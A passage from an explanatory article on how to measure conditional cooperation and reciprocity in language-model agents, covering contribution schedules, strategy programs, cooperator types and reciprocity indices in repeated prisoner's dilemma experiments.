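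3. Send each version to fresh copies many times. Compare the average contributions at each level, and then the slopes.
4. Reword the "have chosen" version without changing its meaning, and measure how far the answers move. If a harmless paraphrase shifts contributions by one token, a gap of one token between supposed and real tells the experimenter nothing about hypothetical questions.
5. Repeat the comparison with earlier rounds added to both versions, first without the model's reasoning from those rounds and then with it.

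If answers have a standard deviation of 4 tokens and there are 100 answers to each version, the difference between the mean answers at a single level has a standard error of about 0.57 tokens. A gap of less than about 1.1 tokens at that level could easily be chance. Averaging over all 21 levels reduces the standard error to about 0.12 tokens.

The histories should come from games that the model really played, partly because experimental economists refuse to deceive their subjects. An invented history may also include moves that the model would never have made, in which case its next answer shows how it continues someone else's game. The test should also include histories in which the other players gave almost nothing, because the two methods differ most on retaliation when used with people.

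If the model gives the same answers in both versions, the schedule can stand in for live decisions of that kind. Matching answers don't show that the model believes the live version is real, because it may treat both as exercises.

### An apparent mismatch

Teo reports both schedules and live play for the same family of models, and the two seem to disagree. The schedules slope upwards, and in people, this kind of conditional cooperation goes with falling contributions. In the human data that Teo uses, from 96 subjects in St. Gallen, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round over ten rounds. When copies of the Qwen models played the same game, average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions fell under only a few combinations of settings, all involving the 3B model and a competitive description of the game, and the steepest fall was 0.63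 tokens a round.

Teo concludes that the models have a sensible response to a stated contribution but don't update their beliefs as the game goes on. That may be right, but the mismatch doesn't establish it, because a rising schedule is compatible with flat or rising contributions. Suppose that every player follows the line a + b·x and expects the others to repeat their last contribution. With a slope between 0 and 1, the group moves towards the point where giving equals expecting:

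x* = a / (1 − b)

For the average human schedule above, the resting point is 0.956/0.575, or about 1.7 tokens, so a group that starts at 8 will decline. Teo's 32B model gave about 8 tokens in the final round under the neutral description, and its slopes ran from 0.47 to 0.70. With those slopes, an intercept between roughly 2.4 and 4.2 tokens would make 8 the resting point, and a group that started below 8 would rise toward it. Teo reports no intercepts, so we can't check this, but the 32B model's schedule could predict its live play quite well.

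Besides differing in whether the contribution is hypothetical, the two prompts also give the model very different information. The live prompt lists each earlier round, including the model's own contributions and earnings, and the model has to guess what the others will contribute next. The schedule prompt gives it the others' contribution but no history. Teo wrote a further prompt asking for the model's guess but doesn't report the answers. With the guesses and the full schedules, anyone could run Fischbacher and Gächter's test on these models and see whether the problem is in the beliefs, the schedule or neither.

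### Asking for the whole strategy as a program

A third method is to have the model write its entire strategy in advance and then run it as code. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) did this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*. They asked ChatGPT-4o to describe a strategy in words and then rewrite it in Python. For each of three prompt styles, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and every strategy played every other in matches of 1,000 rounds.

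Under the basic prompt, cooperative strategies earned 3.00 points a round against each other, the payoff from constant mutual cooperation. Neutral strategies earned 2.99 among themselves, which Willis and colleagues take as a sign that the model leans towards cooperating even when it isn't asked to. Like any cooperation rate, these scores don't measure how the strategies respond to defection.

The matches against aggressive strategies are more informative. In those matches, the cooperative strategies earned 1.55 points a round and their opponents earned 2.09. A player that always cooperates earns 3 points when its opponent cooperates and nothing otherwise, so it would average 1.55 only if its opponent cooperated in about 52 percent of rounds. That opponent would then earn about 3.97 points a round. The aggressive strategies earned barely half that, so the cooperative strategies must have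 defected too, and their cooperation depended considerably on how their opponents played.

A program also produces every row of a schedule from one consistent rule, which separate calls can't ensure. For a public goods game, the model could write a function that takes the others' average contribution and returns the model's contribution. Running it on all 21 values gives a complete schedule. Anyone can also read the code and test it against partners the model hasn't played against.

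The wording of the request still affects the strategies a great deal. When Willis and colleagues asked the model to criticise and revise its strategies, the aggressive ones became more cooperative, and their earnings against cooperative strategies rose from 2.09 to 2.57.

More seriously, the model might not follow its own program in live play. Willis and colleagues chose this method partly because language models can play badly move by move, for instance by not noticing that an opponent is copying them. A program may therefore play better than the model that wrote it. It may also be more conventional than the model's own play, since a model asked for a strategy can reproduce tit-for-tat from a textbook.

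People also sometimes depart from the strategies they submit. Brandts and Charness describe an experiment by Offerman and colleagues in which some subjects received a recommendation to play grim trigger. Eight of these subjects' 30 choices contradicted their submitted strategies, compared with three of 31 among subjects who received no recommendation. In a typical contradiction, a subject had adopted the recommended strategy and then cooperated when it required defection.

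Selten's original procedure guarded against some of this. His subjects wrote complete strategies only after they had played the game and understood it, and they could revise those strategies as the experiment continued. A model could likewise play some live rounds before writing its program, and revise the program later. The experimenter can then have the model play move by move against the program's opponents and count how often it makes the choice its program would have made given the same history. In a search task by Sonnemans, people's decisions matched their written strategies 91.8 percent of the time.

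## Sorting schedules into types of cooperator

People fill in the contribution table in many ways. Fallucchi and colleagues report 397 distinct schedules among 551 people from six experiments, and 381 of those schedules came from one person each. The only common schedules were giving nothing in every row and matching the others exactly. Researchers therefore sort schedules into a few types to compare people with each other or with AI agents.

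- A **free rider** gives nothing, whatever the others give.
- A **conditional cooperator** gives more when the others give more.
- A **hump-shaped contributor** gives more as the others' average rises to about half the endowment, and less after that. Some papers use the name "triangle cooperator".
- An **unconditional contributor** gives the same positive amount in every row.

Most real schedules fit these descriptions only roughly, so the share of each type depends on how much deviation a researcher tolerates.

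### Rules about shape

Fischbacher and colleagues counted a student as a free rider only if all 21 entries were zero. Conditional cooperators were students whose entries rose with the others' average and never fell, plus a few whose entries rose with occasional slight dips. The schedules with dips all had a positive Spearman correlation, significant at the 1 percent level. Spearman's correlation compares rank orders, so it measures whether larger entries go with larger averages, regardless of how much larger they are. The researchers identified hump-shaped schedules by looking at the graphs and put everyone else under "other".

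Other researchers repeated the experiment but did not always apply the same criteria. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation: review and refinement*, collected 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and reclassified them under one set of rules. The refined rules use Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the entries follow a straight line, and put unconditional cooperators in a separate category. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote the pooled shares in the right-hand column.

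| Type | 44 students, 2001 rules | 17 replications, refined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 50% | 61.3% |
| Free riders | 30% | 19.2% |
| Hump-shaped contributors | 14% | 10.4% |
| Everyone else | 7% | 9.1% |

Unconditional contributors are very rare in the pooled data. The 2001 experiment had one, a student who gave a single token in every row. A model with a flat, generous schedule would be unlike almost all human subjects, even if its average contribution looked ordinary.

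Conditional cooperators mostly give less than a full match. In 2001, only 11.9 percent of their entries were above the others' average, and four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched it exactly. The types also partly predict the unconditional contribution, which was not used in the sorting. Free riders gave 2.0 tokens on average, conditional cooperators 8.4 and hump-shaped contributors 9.0. These averages support treating free riders as a separate type, but give no reason to separate conditional cooperators from hump-shaped contributors.

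### Grouping by similarity

An alternative is to group similar schedules first and name the groups afterwards. *Online appendix for Identifying discrete behavioural types* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2018) does this for the 551 schedules using hierarchical clustering. The distance between two schedules is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, row by row. Every schedule starts in its own group. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups, and the researcher decides when to stop.

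To choose the stopping point, Fallucchi and colleagues used the silhouette index, which is high when schedules lie close to their own group and far from the next one. It averaged 0.42 with five groups, 0.40 with four and 0.37 with six. They therefore kept five:

- own-maximisers, who give nothing or nearly nothing (25.8 percent)
- strong conditional cooperators, who match the others or come close (38.8 percent)
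- weak conditional cooperators, who typically give about half as much as the others (18.9 percent)
- unconditional high contributors, who give all or most of their tokens in every row (4.7 percent)
- various (11.8 percent).

The hump has no group of its own. The table below shows what clustering does to the 44 students of 2001.

| Type under the 2001 rules | Own-maximiser | Weak conditional | Strong conditional | Unconditional high | Various |
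|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider (13) | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional cooperator (22) | 1 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| Hump-shaped (6) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other (3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Clustering spreads the 22 conditional cooperators across all five groups. It puts one with the free riders because they gave so little, and another with the unconditional high contributors because they gave so much.

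It is therefore unclear whether the hump deserves its own type. It has appeared in many countries, but Fallucchi and colleagues found no clear case among the 148 people in their 2022 paper. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (Otsubo, Kido and Mori, 2026) offers an evolutionary explanation, based on simulations in which more successful strategies spread. The hump did well in groups of about 7 to 13 when the benefits jumped once contributions reached a threshold, as in a hunt that needs a minimum number of people. A group made up only of hump-shaped contributors falls just short of the threshold, but adding one unconditional cooperator always gets it past the threshold, so the two strategies can coexist and keep free riders out. In groups of four, however, conditional cooperators took over. The standard experiment has groups of four and no threshold, so this account explains the hump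 in people only if they bring the habit with them from other situations.

The results of clustering depend partly on the researcher's choice of method. When Fallucchi and colleagues repeated their analysis with k-means, another common clustering method, 109 of the 551 people ended up in a different group. The two methods found similar numbers of weak conditional cooperators (104 and 112), but only 62 people were in both sets. The groups also depend on the whole data set, so a borderline schedule can change type when a researcher adds new data. In a comparison of AI models, adding a new model could change the type of an older one.

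Fallucchi and colleagues (2022) avoid this with a fixed rule that assigns each schedule to the nearest of five ideal schedules: give nothing, give half of what the others give, match the others fully, always give all 20 tokens, or always give 10.

### Mixture models

A finite mixture model starts from a list of types, like the shape rules, but gives each schedule a probability of belonging to each type. The researcher writes down how each type contributes and how often it makes mistakes, then estimates the shares that fit the data best. If π_k is the share of type k, and f_k(g) is the probability that someone of that type produces schedule g, the probability that g came from type k is

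π_k · f_k(g) / Σ_j π_j · f_j(g).

Bardsley and Moffatt's mixture model, as summarised by Hausladen and colleagues, estimated that 25 percent of participants were free riders and 6 percent were altruists, who cooperate unconditionally. It also estimated an 18.5 percent chance of a random error ("tremble") in early decisions, and this chance fell with experience. The share of altruists is higher than "very rare" suggests, but the model used contributions from repeated play instead of schedules, so the difference may come from the data rather than the method.

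All these methods must handle people who fit no type, and papers often describe these people as confused. Hausladen and colleagues argue that some of them follow a pattern. In data from 2,938 people in repeated games, they identify 21.4 percent as "Switchers", who frequently switch between cooperating and defecting.

### Five schedules sorted by hand

The schedules below have only five rows, to keep the arithmetic short. The columns headed 0 to 20 show how much the agent contributes at each average contribution by the others.

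| Schedule | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | By shape | Nearest ideal schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Free rider | Own-maximiser |
| B | 0 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 18 | Conditional cooperator | Strong conditional cooperator |
| C | 0 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 2 | Hump-shaped | Weak conditional cooperator |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Unconditional contributor | Mid-range contributor |
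| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Conditional cooperator | Own-maximiser |

Schedule E is the borderline case. Its entries rise and never fall, so it has the shape of a conditional cooperator's schedule. But its distance from giving nothing is 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and from giving half it is 0 + 2.5 + 4 + 5.5 + 7 = 19, so by distance E is close to a free rider. Both descriptions are accurate, because the agent responds to what others give, but its response is worth very little to them.

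A mixture model can assign a high probability to the wrong type for the same schedule. Suppose the researcher allows only two types, free riders and exact matchers, and assumes they are equally common. Members of each type follow their rule in 90 percent of entries and otherwise pick a whole number from 0 to 20 at random. An entry that fits the type then has a probability of about 0.905, and any other particular entry has a probability of about 0.0048, which is 190 times smaller. Two of E's entries fit a free rider and one fits a matcher, so the model gives a free rider a probability of 190/191, or 99.5 percent, even though neither type explains the entries of 1, 2 and 3.

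Small details can decide the matter even with all 21 rows. For classification by hand, the 2018 appendix gives cut-offs to apply in order:

1. If the distance from an exact match is at most 61, the schedule is strongly conditional.
2. If the contributions add up to at most 31, it is an own-maximiser's.
3. If the distance from giving 20 throughout is at most 118, it is unconditionally high.
4. Count the rows in which the agent gives more than the others, plus half a point for each row in which it gives the same. If the total is at most 5, the schedule is weakly conditional.
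5. Anything else is "various".

The perfect hump matches the others up to 10 tokens and then falls back to 0. It fails the first three tests, with values of 110, 100 and 320. It matches the others in 11 rows and never exceeds them, which gives it 5.5 points, so it is classified as "various". Lowering one of the matching entries by a token would make it weakly conditional. Of the five ideal schedules, the weakly conditional one is the nearest, at a distance of 72. By shape, the schedule is a hump.

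Experimenters who study AI agents should therefore choose a rule before seeing the data and publish the schedules along with the types. Each schedule also needs at least seven rows to be able to pass a Spearman test at the 0.001 level, which Fallucchi and colleagues use in their later work. Five different numbers fall into rising order by chance once in 120 times, so a five-row schedule can't pass.

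### How stable the types are in people

People's types are fairly stable when the game stays the same. In one study that Baader and colleagues review, subjects filled in a public goods schedule three times over five months, and half chose the same strategy each time.

Changing the payoffs has a larger effect. Baader and colleagues had each subject play eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas, with no feedback between games. Mutual cooperation was always worth 500 points, but the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator was 100 in some games and 300 in others, and the partner's loss varied too. The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27 to 48 percent among online workers and from 28 to 48 percent among Nottingham students. More than 70 percent of each group changed strategy at least once. Subjects were more likely to cooperate conditionally when defecting gained them less and reduced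 the partner's payoff more.

In a second experiment with 64 games, 12 percent of second movers always took the higher payoff after the partner cooperated, and 6 percent always cooperated. Most of the others varied their choices with the payoffs. Baader and colleagues estimate that 66 percent of all second movers put significant positive weight on the partner's earnings. A person with a stable concern for others can therefore be a conditional cooperator in one game and a free rider in the next.

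This looks inconsistent with Thöni and Volk, who found similar shares of conditional cooperators in experiments with different payoffs and group sizes. The difference may partly come from how the experiments record choices. A second mover in a prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect, so a change in payoffs can change their type. In the 21-row table, someone whose slope falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when the payoffs change is still classified as a conditional cooperator.

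Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games*, gave 232 online workers both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods table. Of the 134 who cooperated conditionally in the prisoner's dilemma, 93 percent were also conditional cooperators in the table under the refined rules. But so were 60 percent of the other workers, which makes the 93 percent less impressive. Of the 78 who always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, 27 were free riders in the table and 44 were conditional cooperators.

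Eichenseer and Moser suggest that some people misunderstand the longer task and fill in a rising schedule by mistake. People also submit rising schedules when the other players are computers, which fits this explanation. Almost 80 percent of strong conditional cooperators cooperated conditionally in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with half of the weak ones. Fallucchi and colleagues found that strong conditional cooperators stood out in all four of their games, while weak ones were hard to tell from own-maximisers in two. A weakly rising schedule is therefore poor evidence of how someone will act elsewhere.

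Group size hardly changes the share of conditional cooperators. Li and Noussair tested the same people in groups of different sizes. The strategies those people chose imply that conditional cooperators expect others to cooperate more in larger groups, and this expectation is correct. Contributions could therefore rise with group size without anyone changing type.

A player's contributions in live play can also be a poor guide to type. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, observed 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, who played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Contributions split early into a high path and a low path, and players rarely switched afterwards. Groups in which about 60 percent of members contributed more than average in the first few rounds were very likely to finish high. Papamichalis and colleagues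 estimated that a change in what the others gave in the last round shifted a player's next contribution almost one for one. Two villagers with identical schedules could therefore finish far apart because one of them started among generous partners, and someone who saw only the final rounds might label one a cooperator and the other a free rider. Personal differences also mattered, and villagers with more friends gave more.

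### Many runs of one model

An average schedule can hide different types of cooperator, even in human data. In the 2001 experiment, the average schedule rises with the others' contributions, although 13 of the 44 students gave nothing in any row. Overlooking these types is easier with a language model, because all the schedules come from one model and averaging them seems natural.

An average slope of 0.5 can come from a model that gives half of what the others give on every run, or from one that matches them fully on some runs and free rides on the rest. When the others give 20, someone who deals with the second model once will see it give either 20 or 0, never 10. Teo's slope of 0.55 for the largest Qwen model could come from either pattern.

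The spread of the answers helps to distinguish them. If a share p of runs match fully and the rest give nothing, the average contribution in the row for x is p·x, and its standard deviation is

x · √(p(1 − p)).

If p is one half, the standard deviation is 2 tokens when the others give 4 and 10 tokens when they give 20. A plot of the individual answers in the top row would show two separate clumps.

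The experimenter should therefore classify each run first, report the share of runs of each type, and average only within types. A run must cover the whole schedule, either as one completed table or as 21 questions asked in shuffled order in the same conversation. Answers collected in a separate call for each row can't be classified this way, but they are a useful check. If the completed tables divide into matchers and free riders but the separate answers for the top row are all near 10, the model is probably choosing its first table entry at random and then staying consistent with it.

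The opposite mistake is to treat random variation as a population of different types. Suppose a model gives 6 + 0.4x tokens on average, and each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of 4. With 21 rows, the estimated slope has a standard error of 4/√770, or about 0.14, so only about half of the runs would show a significant rise at the 1 percent level, and fewer than a quarter would at the 0.1 percent level. Using the 1 percent level, the experimenter would report that half the runs are conditional cooperators and half are "other", even though the same process produced them all. Misclassification would be even more common for a model that gives about 10 tokens in every row, with some noise. If runs were classified by shape, almost all of this model's runs would count as "other" because their entries are not exactly constant.

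To test whether the types are real, the experimenter can fit one slope to the even-numbered rows of each run and another to the odd-numbered rows, then check whether the two slopes agree across runs. If half the runs are matchers and half are free riders, a run with a steep slope in one set of rows will also have a steep slope in the other. If the differences between runs are only noise, the two slopes will be unrelated.

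Even types that pass this test may last only for a single run. If something in the prompt, such as an assigned personality or a saved history, reliably produces matchers, the experimenter should classify each combination of model and prompt separately. Otherwise, the share of runs in each type is a probability for a single agent. A figure of 61.3 percent conditional cooperators among people means that about six in ten people would respond to what others give, while the same figure from repeated runs of one model means that the model would do so in about six runs out of ten.

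## Estimating reciprocity from repeated games

Most experiments on cooperation between language models don't collect schedules. They record a series of rounds between two players, usually in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers then try to work out how each player responded to the other. The simplest summary is the reciprocity index:

index = P(cooperate | partner cooperated last round) − P(cooperate | partner defected last round)

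Tit-for-tat scores 1. Players that always cooperate, always defect, or choose by coin toss score 0. A player that does the opposite of its partner's last move scores −1.

### The index in 25 models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and computed the index from the ten that involve cooperation. These include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The models knew how many rounds they would play and saw the full history before each choice. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five repetitions of each pairing. The other nine, frontier models in early 2026, played only the scripted strategies and faced each one once per game.

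The table shows nine of the 25 results, in percent, with the labels that Affonso gave them.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83.3 | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 74.7 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 | Strict reciprocator |
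| GPT-5.3 | 34.0 | 1.8 | 32.2 | Weak reciprocator |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 27.9 | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 | 7.7 | Unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | −7.9 | Anti-reciprocator |

Researchers should always report the rates of cooperation after cooperation and after defection alongside the index, because models with similar scores can behave differently. GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek R1 have similar scores, but DeepSeek R1 cooperates about twelve times as often after a defection. A model that rarely cooperates also can't score high, even if its response is strong in relative terms. GPT-5 Mini is almost four times as likely to cooperate after cooperation as after defection, so "unconditional" is not quite accurate.

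Pooling several games can also produce a positive index when agents don't reciprocate. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and both cooperate in 80 percent of rounds in one game and 20 percent in another. Within each game, the index is zero. Across both games, each agent cooperates 68 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 32 percent of the time after it defected, so the index is 0.36. Affonso's sixteen cheaper models played each other in games with very different payoffs, so some of the reciprocity in their pooled scores could be spurious in this way.

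Llama's negative score may partly reflect the mix of games. One of the ten is the El Farol bar game, in which going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60 percent of people go. Doing the opposite of what others did last time can be sensible in that game, rather than a perverse response to kindness.

### What the labels can and cannot establish

Affonso calls a model a strict reciprocator if it cooperates more than 60 percent of the time after cooperation and less than 10 percent of the time after defection. A model that cooperates less than 3 percent of the time after defection is a grudge-holder, which Affonso likens to grim trigger. GPT-4.1 cooperates only 1.5 percent of the time after defection, which fits the grudge-holder rule, but the published table lists it as a strict reciprocator. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates after defection almost twice as often as GPT-4.1 and is classified as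 a grudge-holder.

Correcting the label would not help much, because these percentages rest on very few cooperative choices. GPT-4.1 cooperated after 3 of 195 defections (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 4.4 percent), Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181 (1.2 to 6.3 percent), and Claude Opus 4.6 after 8 of 179 (2.3 to 8.6 percent). All three intervals include the 3 percent cut-off. The true uncertainty is larger, because these intervals treat every round as independent, while rounds in the same game affect each other. Claude's 648 responses, for example, come from only 72 games. Resampling whole games accounts for this dependence.

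Even with unlimited data, the labels would not identify grim trigger. In a ten-round game where the partner defects only in round 3, rounds 2 to 10 contain eight responses to cooperation and one to defection.

- Tit-for-tat defects once, in round 4. It cooperates after all eight cooperative moves and not after the defection, so its rates are 100 and 0 percent. Affonso's rule makes it a grudge-holder.
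- Grim trigger defects from round 4 onwards. It cooperates after only two of the eight cooperative moves, so its rates are 25 and 0 percent. Affonso's rule makes it a weak reciprocator.

The rule therefore labels the forgiving strategy as unforgiving. A grudge shows in how an agent acts after its partner has returned to cooperating, but a rate based only on the last round combines those cases with rounds in which the partner had never defected. In Akata and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected only once, which is much better evidence of a grudge than a low rate of cooperation after defection.

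### Mistaking habit for reciprocity

The index has a more serious problem, which affects any game in which the partner responds to the agent. Suppose an agent ignores its partner. In each round, it repeats its own last move with a probability of 90 percent and otherwise switches. Its partner plays tit-for-tat.

The partner's last move is a copy of what the agent did two rounds ago. The agent's current move matches its move from two rounds ago if it has repeated itself twice (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or switched twice (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). So after the partner cooperated, the agent cooperates 82 percent of the time, and after the partner defected, it cooperates 18 percent of the time. The index is

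0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

An agent that ignores its partner can score 0.64 against tit-for-tat, which is close to GPT-4.1's score. In general, an agent that repeats its own last move with probability s scores (2s − 1)² against tit-for-tat. The same agent that scored 0.64 would score −0.64 against a partner that does the opposite of the agent's last move, so the index can depend entirely on the choice of partner.

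Ten of Affonso's thirteen scripted strategies for cooperation games respond to the model's moves. The other three are an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and a random player. Affonso reports that the Claude frontier models cooperated in every round with the unconditional cooperator and much less with the unconditional defector. Habit can't fully explain this difference, because the models almost always cooperated in the first round, and an agent acting from habit would mostly have kept cooperating with both. A middling score on the index is much weaker evidence that a model responds to its partner.

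### Randomising the partner's moves

The cleanest remedy is to pair the agent with a partner whose moves don't depend on the agent's. If the partner chooses by coin toss each round, the habitual agent above cooperates equally often after the partner cooperates and after it defects, so the agent's index falls to zero.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all long since superseded, against partners that cooperated with a fixed probability, which varied from 0 to 1 across games. They ran each 100-round game 100 times. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds unless the partner always cooperated, in which case it almost always did too. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with partners that cooperated up to 40 percent of the time, but became much more cooperative once the partner's rate passed roughly 60 to 70 percent. GPT-3.5 changed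 more gradually and never reached full cooperation.

These curves show that all three models responded to their partner's general behaviour, but not whether they responded to its last move, because each point compares whole games with different partners. To get the index, a researcher would have to split the rounds by the partner's last move separately at each probability. Fontana and colleagues also measured how often a model copied its partner's last move, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean the model was responding to that move, since an agent that always cooperates would match a 90 percent cooperator in about nine rounds out of ten.

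Long games are also harder to interpret because a model's behavior can depend on how much of the history the prompt includes. When the prompt included the full history of a game against a constant defector, Llama 2 stopped cooperating after five to ten rounds, then drifted back to full cooperation after the fiftieth. With only the last ten rounds in the prompt, it kept defecting, which is why Fontana and colleagues chose a ten-round window.

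A random partner also gives an agent no strategic reason to reciprocate, because nothing the agent does affects the partner's later moves. An agent that works this out and is maximizing its points should defect throughout, so its index may be lower than it would be with a partner that responds. One compromise is a partner that plays tit-for-tat but reverses its move at random in, say, a fifth of rounds, with the agent told before the game that moves sometimes go wrong. The chance of a reversal is then the same in every round, whatever the agent did before. Comparing the agent's next moves after reversed and unreversed rounds in which the partner had planned the same move isolates the effect of the partner's actual move.

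### Taking the agent's own last move into account

Where the games have already been played, researchers can divide the rounds by the agent's own last move as well as the partner's. This gives the four conditional probabilities of a memory-one strategy, written p(CC), p(CD) and so on, with the agent's move first. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han and colleagues turn the four into three contrasts:

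- reciprocity = ½ [p(CC) − p(CD) + p(DC) − p(DD)]
- persistence = ½ [p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD)]
- matching = ½ [p(CC) − p(CD) − p(DC) + p(DD)]

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move on the agent's probability of cooperating, with the agent's own last move held fixed. Persistence is the effect of the agent's own last move, with the partner's held fixed. Matching is high when an agent cooperates after both players made the same choice and defects after they made different ones. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the other two measures, while win-stay, lose-shift scores 1 on matching and 0 on the others. The habitual agent cooperates with probability 0.9 after its own cooperation and 0.1 after its own defection, whatever its partner did, so its persistence is 0.8 and its reciprocity is 0.

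Han and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of measuring reciprocity as p(CD) − p(DC). This difference equals persistence minus reciprocity, so it can make an agent that reciprocates appear to do the opposite.

The main results cover five models, and an appendix adds a sixth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model played 2,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemma games against copies of itself, across several languages and payoff sizes.

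| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.17 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

Persistence is larger than reciprocity in all six models, though for Claude the 95 percent interval for the difference barely excludes zero (0.001 to 0.092). Reciprocity is clearly positive in four models and clearly negative in two. So these models respond to their partners, but a raw index could easily make them look far more reciprocal than they are.

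But the persistence figures are probably too high. The prompt told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, and Han and colleagues appear to have pooled the two groups when they calculated the contrasts. An agent's last move then predicts its next one partly because it reveals which instruction the agent received. Qwen cooperated in 7.2 percent of rounds under one instruction and 79.8 percent under the other. If it had chosen at random at those two rates, with no memory of earlier rounds, the pooled data would still show a persistence of about 0.54, which is most of the 0.75 in the table. Pooling inflates persistence whenever the agents differ in how cooperative they are, so researchers should estimate the contrasts separately for each prompt.

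This problem is less likely to affect the reciprocity figures, because the experiment used every combination of the two instructions, so an agent's instruction did not predict its partner's.

Controlling for an agent's own last move doesn't account for longer habits. An agent that always repeats its own move from two rounds ago still looks like a perfect reciprocator against a tit-for-tat partner, because the partner's last move is a copy of that same move. Randomising the partner's moves removes this error too.

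The method also needs all four outcomes to occur. Two copies of a cooperative model may never produce a round in which only one of them defects. Han and colleagues therefore required at least 30 observations of each outcome in their more detailed comparisons, and dropped 38 of their 250 combinations of model, language and payoff size.

### Asking for the five probabilities

Pal and colleagues avoided missing outcomes by describing each of the four possible outcomes to the model in a new prompt. They asked each of their five models 50 times for an opening move and 50 times for a move after each outcome, or 250 calls per model. Because the experimenters set both players' previous moves, a habit can't be mistaken for a response to the partner.

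The table shows the results for Pal and colleagues' basic prompt, which described an interaction "over several rounds". The last two columns give the contrasts from the previous section. GPT-5's values after CC, CD and DD are approximate, taken from the two strategies that Pal and colleagues place it between.

| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy | Reciprocity | Persistence |
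|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Forgiver | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat | 0.58 | −0.14 |

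Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat that sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. Claude and GPT-4o have the same reciprocity score, although only Claude goes back to cooperating after mutual defection. All four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, are therefore worth reporting.

Llama 3.3 70B has the highest reciprocity in this table and the only negative index in Affonso's. The two experiments used the same model but differed in almost everything else. Affonso used ten games, a known final round, the full history and more random sampling, while Pal and colleagues used one game and showed the model only the previous round. Either result could be right for its own set-up, but neither shows whether Llama reciprocates in general.

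Researchers can also use the probabilities to calculate how a strategy would do against partners it has not played. Pal and colleagues tested whether each strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other strategy can earn more against it than it earns against itself. All five strategies are equilibria in a game that never ends. If each round has a 1 percent chance of being the last, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies still are.

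Claude's strategy shows why such a small chance matters. Against a partner that always defects, Forgiver cooperates in the first round, defects in the second because its partner exploited it, and cooperates again in the third. The defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3 points a round, the same as a cooperative partner would earn. Because the 5 comes first, the defector comes out slightly ahead if the game might stop at any point. Forgiver therefore gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate, even though its own cooperation is conditional.

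Because the history is invented, the prompt may attribute a move to the model that it would never have made. The method also assumes that one round of history is enough, but Claude's answers to two-round histories showed that this is not true for Claude.

### Estimating the mix of strategies

When researchers have records of play but can't question the players, they can estimate which strategies best explain the records. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced the usual method, strategy frequency estimation, for human experiments in 2011. It is a mixture model like those used to sort contribution schedules.

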